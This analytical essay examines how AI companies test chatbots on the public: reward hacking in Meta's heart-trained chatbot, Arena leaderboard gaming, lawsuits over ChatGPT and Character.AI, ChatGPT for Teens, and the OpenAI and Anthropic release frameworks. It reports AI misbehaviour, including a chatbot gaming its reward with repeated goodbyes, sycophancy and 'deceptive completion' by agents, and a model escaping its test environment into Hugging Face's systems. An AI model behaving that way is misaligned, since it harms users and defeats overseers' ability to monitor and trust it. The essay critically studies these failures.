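The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also exploited users' habit of leaving hearts at the end of a chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both trained versions.

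Han and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the method could raise hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The moderate version was a better compromise, but the evidence for its increase in hearts is weaker than it looks because the researchers treated a million prompts as independent, even though one enthusiastic user may leave many hearts. The larger increase would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but the smaller one might not.

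Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta measured in A/B tests. Meta could therefore predict users' approval of a version without testing it on users. But the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so the researchers recommended using it only with separate checks for accuracy and safety.

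Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing whether real users approve of harmful conversations. Among Claude conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

This finding means that a company can't use a high rating as evidence that a conversation was harmless. It doesn't prove that people liked the harmful part, because they may give more thumbs-ups in emotional conversations generally, as Meta's data on hearts suggest.

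None of these later studies found a real chatbot that had learned to single out susceptible users. GPT-4o flattered people so indiscriminately that they noticed within a weekend. A model that flattered only the people who wanted to believe it would be much harder to catch. Many chatbots now remember facts about a user from earlier conversations, which could help them target such people. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

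### Public votes on unnamed models

Companies can also use Arena, a website that began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, to get users' opinions of a model before releasing it. A visitor types a question, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that some models appear under codenames because their makers have not released them yet. This is also public testing, but the participants have chosen to compare models and can find out that some are unreleased.

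Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%, and one with a 10-point lead only about 51%. Arena finds the scores that best explain all the votes. A win against a strong model therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one, and the site can compare two models that have never been paired in a vote.

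In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of giving large companies an unfair advantage. They examined data on about two million votes and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and tested four private versions as part of the study.

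Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. If luck typically moves a score about five points up or down (one standard deviation), the highest score among 27 identical models will be about ten points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the real site. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

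LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that chooses its highest score benefits from this noise. LMArena estimated that a company would gain about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new people voted on the released model.

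They also rejected a simulation in which private testing added far more, because the researchers had assumed how much the versions differed. This criticism is fair, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives two inconsistent results for the simulation: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. The operators' figure of 11 points is more believable as an estimate of luck alone, but a gain of that size can still matter. In October 2026, only 13 points separated the second-placed text model from the tenth, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

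New votes remove the effect of luck, but not a version's real advantage in pleasing voters. If a company tries 27 versions that differ in tone and length, the winner may really be the one that Arena's visitors like best. The operators see this as a benefit, since the site helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will fit their models to the site without making them better in general. Both can be right, depending on whether voters reward accurate answers or just an appealing style.

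The case of Llama 4 gives the critics some support. Meta had entered a version customised to win people's votes, and the site said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. The ordinary version did much worse when it joined the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. People who chose Llama 4 because of its original ranking would therefore have got a different version from the one that was ranked.

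Singh and colleagues also called the private testing undisclosed, but LMArena's operators pointed to their *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published in March 2024, which said that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. In their reply, however, the operators promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording had been incomplete. Willison complained that in their first replies the operators avoided the main point, that companies could test dozens of models and quietly drop the ones that did badly.

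The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allow a company to test several unreleased versions, subject to the site's capacity. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each version unless the company withdraws it, then gives the company the results privately. If the company releases a version, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new people have voted, which deals fairly well with lucky scores. But the rules don't require Arena to publish the scores of versions that a company drops, and they set no fixed limit on how many versions a company may test. Singh and colleagues had asked for both requirements, suggesting a maximum of three versions at a time.

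Besides a score, Arena gives the makers of unreleased models conversations from the site, with personal details removed, so they learn what visitors ask as well as how they vote. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data. Its win rate on an automated test that imitates Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena's operators objected that a language model had judged the test, so the result doesn't prove that real voters would have preferred the trained model.

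The site has grown into a large business that sells evaluations to AI companies. By its own count, Arena has more than 10 million monthly users, who have held 700 million conversations and cast 82 million votes. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some parts of the site don't ask for a vote. The voters are people who enjoy comparing chatbots or want free access to them. They usually see a model's name only after voting and then get a new pair of models, so they can't judge how a model would behave toward them over several months.

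Since July 2026, Arena has also published scores for models before people vote on them. It trained a reward model on millions of past votes to predict how people would vote, which produces a ranking in under an hour. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, this ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. But a model that imitates voters will also imitate their tendency to favor confident or flattering answers.

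In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion" by AI agents in real use, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Voters can easily miss such faults. For example, a voter comparing two finished pieces of work may well prefer the one whose agent only pretended to check it.

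## Who is harmed before a fault is found, and can the harm be undone?

People go on using a faulty chatbot until the company notices the fault and fixes it. The number of people harmed in that time is roughly:

people exposed each week × share of them harmed each week × weeks until the fix

A quick repair shortens only part of the time that users are exposed to harm. Suppose that a flattering model seriously harms one in a million users a week (an invented rate) and has 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that month lasted about five days, so it would have harmed about 360 people. The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, and it was first released in late March, about 19 weeks before GPT-5. Even if it was only a quarter as harmful, it would have harmed about 2,400 people in those 19 weeks.

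The formula is crude. It may count the same person in several weeks, and it leaves out people who never use the chatbot. It also assumes a constant risk, although an unhealthy attachment may take months to form.

### Vulnerable users and harmed users

OpenAI published some figures on the first number in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated how many people showed possible signs of three problems in a given week. It gave only percentages, but *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million.

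| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows can't be added together, because some people showed more than one sign.

These are estimates of how many vulnerable people were talking to ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. About 1.4% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year, according to a 2023 government survey, so any service this large will have many such users. ChatGPT may have helped some of them and made others worse. To find out how many it harmed, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who used a different version or no chatbot.

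OpenAI also warned that its detection system can't catch enough of the real cases without raising some false alarms. If one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, a system that catches 80% of them but also flags 0.07% of everybody else would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of them by mistake.

Multiplying these numbers by the failure rate in OpenAI's tests wouldn't give an estimate of the harm either. The October version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide, but the company had chosen those conversations because they were difficult. A reply that breaks OpenAI's guidelines also may not harm anyone. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

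OpenAI estimated that in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, its improvements had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% since mid-August. By that estimate, people who had such conversations in August were nearly three times as likely to get a bad reply as people who had them after the improvements. Almost three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. These changes support its claim that it learns from use, but they did not help users in those earlier conversations.

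### What the courts have decided

Lawsuits describe individual injuries in much more detail, but a complaint gives only one side's account. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They alleged that the company could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

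OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a court filing covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Both points are relevant, but neither rules out harm, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and make things worse in another. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards needed to be more reliable in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

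More families sued that November. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of an early group of eight cases were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Protections for teenagers would not have covered three of the five. A San Francisco court now handles these and later cases together, but combining them does not decide who is right. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026.

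One of the coordinated cases involves a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and his estate has brought a separate federal suit. In April 2026 a federal judge let that suit continue, but he ruled only on whether the two cases could run at the same time, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Other plaintiffs have sued over a mass shooting in Canada. In November, OpenAI argued that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

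The cases against Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, got further but ended in settlements. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a deep relationship with the service's chatbots. Dupré reported in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* that the companies argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The judge wasn't persuaded at that early stage and allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed, though she still had to prove them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and four others. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the terms were not immediately available. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and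 embarrassing, so a settlement is weak evidence of fault.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, so these aren't eight independent investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the state would not let technology companies use its children "as lab rats" (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*).

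OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young users that many other AI products lack. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, but Geo News reported in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) that they had not proved their allegations in court. The states may find their case easier to prove than the families will find theirs, because a state can usually win under consumer protection law by proving that a company misled people, without proving that its product caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore not settle whether ChatGPT caused any deaths.

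### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI had tried to address many of these complaints two months earlier, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT switches on for users who give an age between 13 and 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" and said the chatbot would encourage students to work through their homework, remind them to take breaks, and avoid romantic language or any suggestion that it had feelings. Parents who linked their account to their child's could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and would get alerts in some high-risk situations, now including eating disorders.

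Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that employees would review all flagged content and that the company aimed to alert parents within an hour. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of the child safety group Fairplay said OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a smaller group first, to see whether they left teenagers better off. OpenAI instead planned to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

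Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the most detailed outside test. This American non-profit, which reviews media and technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. They included 390 different messages about mental health, and three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a referral to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. The replies to those 201 messages changed as follows:

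| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

With about 200 messages, the three-point fall in referrals of any kind could easily be chance, but the ten-point fall in mentions of hotlines probably isn't. For messages about depression, the share of replies mentioning a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Nearly every reply before the launch included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. Some replies improved. For example, those about drugs and alcohol mentioned a hotline 58% of the time, up from 4%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen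 features may not have caused all the differences.

The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and generally didn't give out methods of self-harm. But it talked like a friend, and it never moved testers' adult accounts into the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13.

In one conversation, a tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted with a notice that the user was giving feedback on a new version and a prompt to choose which of two replies they preferred. OpenAI was therefore testing its product on a user who appeared to be a child in a psychotic crisis.

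The most disputed finding concerns the alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour. No parent got an alert. In the wider testing, two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious message, and two after the launch arrived within an hour. Common Sense concluded that alerts depend more on weeks of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is. The eating disorder alerts OpenAI announced on 18 August didn't start working until 10 September.

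Tom Siegel, who runs the Common Sense institute that did the tests, said the product was "rushed to market" in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*. OpenAI answered that an account must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start, so much of the testing may have ended too early. It also said a technical problem may have delayed some messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense checked and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

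OpenAI's reply seriously weakens the claim about how alerts work. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but testers had also linked them for longer, so either could explain the alerts. The three-hour delay doesn't explain the fall in hotline referrals, because those don't depend on a linked account. Nor does it excuse the launch. Safe on Social, an online safety company, compared the delay to a smoke alarm that needs three hours to warm up (ACCESS Newswire, 2026). OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after Common Sense had done its tests, so a parent who linked accounts because of an emergency that evening would have expected alerts to work immediately.

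Common Sense isn't neutral, because it campaigns for stricter rules on children's use of AI, but its institute also gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, as the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) disclosed. Common Sense's evidence shows that OpenAI announced features before they worked, though it doesn't prove that anybody at the company hurried. OpenAI could also have found the fall in referrals without exposing any teenagers, by sending the same 201 messages to the old and new versions before the launch.

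### Harm to people in photographs

Some faults mainly harm people who aren't using the chatbot. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its chatbot Grok into the social network X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and girls in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

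People noticed the fault quickly. By 2 January, French ministers had reported the images to prosecutors and India's government had demanded changes. X limited image generation on its network to paying customers on 9 January, and on 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's X account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In February, Reuters reporters still got sexualised pictures from Grok after telling it that the people in them had not consented.

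xAI's chatbot produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so xAI could have prevented around half a million by acting two days sooner. It learned very little from the public release that it couldn't have known beforehand, because people had been using AI to make fake nude pictures for years. A tester with a photograph of a consenting colleague could have found the fault in minutes.

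### What a rollback repairs

A rollback can remove a faulty version within about a day, but it doesn't undo the harm already done, and some harm, such as a death, is permanent. X can delete a picture from its own site, but not the copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. Somebody who stopped taking medicine or left a partner on a chatbot's advice has to repair the damage without the company's help, and may never learn that the advice came from a faulty version.

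Lawsuits can bring compensation, but slowly. Garcia waited almost two years after her son's death for a settlement, and Raine's parents were still waiting at the end of 2026. The company responsible may also run out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In an American bankruptcy, lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property are generally paid before people with unpaid injury claims. A company that wants to test on the public could set aside money or buy insurance for injuries before it starts.

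### The cost of taking a model away

Withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt people who have become attached to it. After the backlash over GPT-4o's withdrawal in August 2025, OpenAI restored the model within days for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. Some users tried to build a copy by training another model on GPT-4o's replies.

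Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted in the article, thought some of these people could feel something like the grief of losing a friend. Johnson also thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts.

But keeping the model for another six months also risked harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* pointed out that many of the lawsuits over deaths name GPT-4o, and more users could become attached to the model while it remained available. If a model is merely too agreeable, a company could reasonably close it to new users first, then give existing users a few months' notice and some help with the change. If a model is encouraging people to kill themselves, the company should switch it off the same day, even though some users will grieve.

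### Benefits that a delay would withhold

A delay can also lead to deaths if a chatbot helps people who have nobody else to talk to. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and covered only people who had kept using the product, so it can't show how many others Replika harmed.

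A randomised trial at Dartmouth College, published in 2025, is stronger evidence. Michael Heinz and colleagues gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, users with depression had improved considerably more than those on the waiting list. But Therabot's makers had trained it on therapy conversations written for the purpose, and staff monitored its messages and could step in. The trial shows what a supervised chatbot can do, and how developers can learn from real patients without a public release.

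OpenAI's case for giving teenagers access mostly stresses learning. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure doesn't measure how much they learn. The paper also argues that keeping them away until adulthood would leave them less prepared for a technology that will shape their lives. In Common Sense's tests with the tutoring mode switched off, ChatGPT for Teens usually suggested turning it on, but then completed the homework in all 80 cases, compared with about 80% of cases before the launch.

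As with new drugs, the harm from delaying a release depends on what people have in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new chatbot would prevent 50 suicide attempts a week and cause 10. If people have nothing else, a four-week delay leads to 160 more attempts. If the company uses the delay to halve the number the chatbot causes, there are then five fewer attempts a week, so it takes 32 weeks to offset the 160. If people already have an older version that prevents 45 and causes 10, the same delay leads to only 20 more attempts, which the improvement offsets in four weeks.

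Teenagers already had ChatGPT in August 2026, so they would have lost little help with homework if OpenAI had postponed the teen version. But the delay would also have postponed some safety improvements, such as the better replies about drugs. OpenAI could have released those improvements immediately and tried the alerts with a few thousand families who knew the alerts might not work.

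## Who judges that a model is ready, and under what pressure?

OpenAI decided for itself that ChatGPT for Teens was ready, and AI companies make most of their release decisions this way. For a few extreme dangers, they have published rules that connect test results to a decision. The best known include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

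### How OpenAI turns test results into a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research so much that people might lose control of it. OpenAI chose them by five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and new if people couldn't have caused it with the tools of about 2021.

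Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

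A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker may find a way round the refusals. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower tests, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.
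4. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
6. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it, and OpenAI's leaders have the final say on what is sufficient. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for not specifying a level of assurance and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since the company must run the tests, record its reasoning and give employees a summary if they ask. But leaders who want to launch still have wide discretion to decide that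 the safeguards are good enough.

The rules for Critical models were also unfinished when OpenAI first needed them. Under the 2025 version of its framework, the company had to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but it hadn't specified any. In August 2026 OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

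OpenAI therefore tightened its safeguards and judged them sufficient within about a month. That judgment may have been correct, but a company that writes its rules while a release is pending is under much more commercial pressure than one that wrote them years earlier.

### How Anthropic decides

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the few experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The third covers models that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times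 the cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the danger of hacking, although its main policy has no separate threshold for hacking. A company can evidently hold a model back for a danger that its main policy doesn't list.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models, instead of a full report for each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Each risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then approve it and make the final decision on any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,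 an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally learn of this afterwards.

At both companies, executives responsible for the business also make the final decision about safety. Anthropic's policy includes some checks on them. Employees can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

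### If a rival releases first

Both companies leave themselves some freedom to respond to a less careful competitor. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.

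Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI might reason that determined attackers will use the rival's model anyway, and weaken its own safeguards until they stop only 70%. The rule prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but how far it can relax its safeguards depends on what the least careful company does.

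In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, and the new version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

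Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is when it would be under the most pressure to release. It can still choose to wait, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April after readers questioned the wording. If it goes ahead largely because others are creating the risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

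The argument about rivals is reasonable for harms that an attacker can cause equally well with either company's model, but not for most ordinary faults. If a rival releases a chatbot that encourages delusions, a careful company's users are no worse off, and if the company lowered its standards in response, it would harm them too.

### Ordinary faults mostly fall outside the rules

Flattery and false answers don't meet the criteria in OpenAI's framework, which is better suited to sudden, obvious disasters. If ChatGPT gravely harmed 1% of the 560,000 weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people, enough for the harm to count as severe. But the harm would build up one person at a time, and OpenAI would find it hard to separate from illness that the chatbot hadn't caused.

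Until 2025 the framework came closer to covering manipulation, because it included persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. On 15 April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would instead handle persuasion through measures such as its rules for models' behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Nine days later OpenAI began rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update. The old category probably wouldn't have stopped that update, since it was mainly about changing people's minds on subjects such as politics, but the timing shows how little OpenAI's strictest process had to do with the fault that soon embarrassed it.

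OpenAI replies that the framework is only one part of its safety work, which covers many smaller harms, and that a high bar keeps attention on the worst ones. Anthropic similarly deals with other harms through its usage policy and research on social effects. This division is sensible, because a committee that has to discuss every rude or mistaken answer will have less time to consider biological weapons. It also means users can look up who decides whether a model is too good at hacking, but can't find an equally clear procedure for deciding whether it flatters people too much.

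### Evidence of pressure

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into one week that May to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that staff had completed the tests, but that this wasn't the best way to do them.

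No catastrophe followed, and the employees had expected the model to pass, so the report is better evidence about the process than about the model. Once a company has announced a launch event, the people who judge the test results know that a bad one would disrupt the company's plans.

After interviewing eight people familiar with the process, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

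Automated tests are a good way to check for known faults, since a computer can run a large set of questions in hours, but they are less convincing as a way to find new ones. An expert who needs two months to discover how to get something dangerous out of a model won't find it in a few days, however many standard tests run in the meantime. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published the new Preparedness Framework, in which it justified automated tests by the faster pace of releases and kept expert studies as an occasional check on them.

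The most serious report is The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes a July 2026 investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. According to it, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees continued to find dangerous answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. Over about a year, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

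A company can have good reasons to lower a rating, such as tests showing that beginners still fail in the laboratory despite the model's help. Executives also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. This is a real drawback of strict filters and a reason to design better safeguards or give researchers special access, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. The Decoder's summary includes no explanation from OpenAI for the lower rating. OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but didn't report them to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

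Some of those guides may have repeated information that was already easy to find. OpenAI accounts for this in its threshold by comparing a model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2021. Outsiders would need to see the test results to know whether GPT-5 exceeded that baseline.

Another dispute is about who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that July. OpenAI said the team remained.

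Companies also misjudge danger when they face no deadline. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company then required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, intended to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs. Competitors can train about a fifth more on the same machines without it, so they have a strong incentive to skip it if nobody checks.

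### Adult mode

OpenAI has also put off releases that it had promised or planned. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, but the feature had not launched by March 2026. OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages was misclassifying 12% of minors as adults, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. Those minors would have access to sexual conversations. OpenAI could make the software more cautious, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors.

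OpenAI faced other obstacles besides age checks. Its advisers feared that users would become too attached to the chatbot or use it compulsively, and Altman's promise had surprised many staff and executives. OpenAI also said it was giving other products priority. It told the newspaper that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

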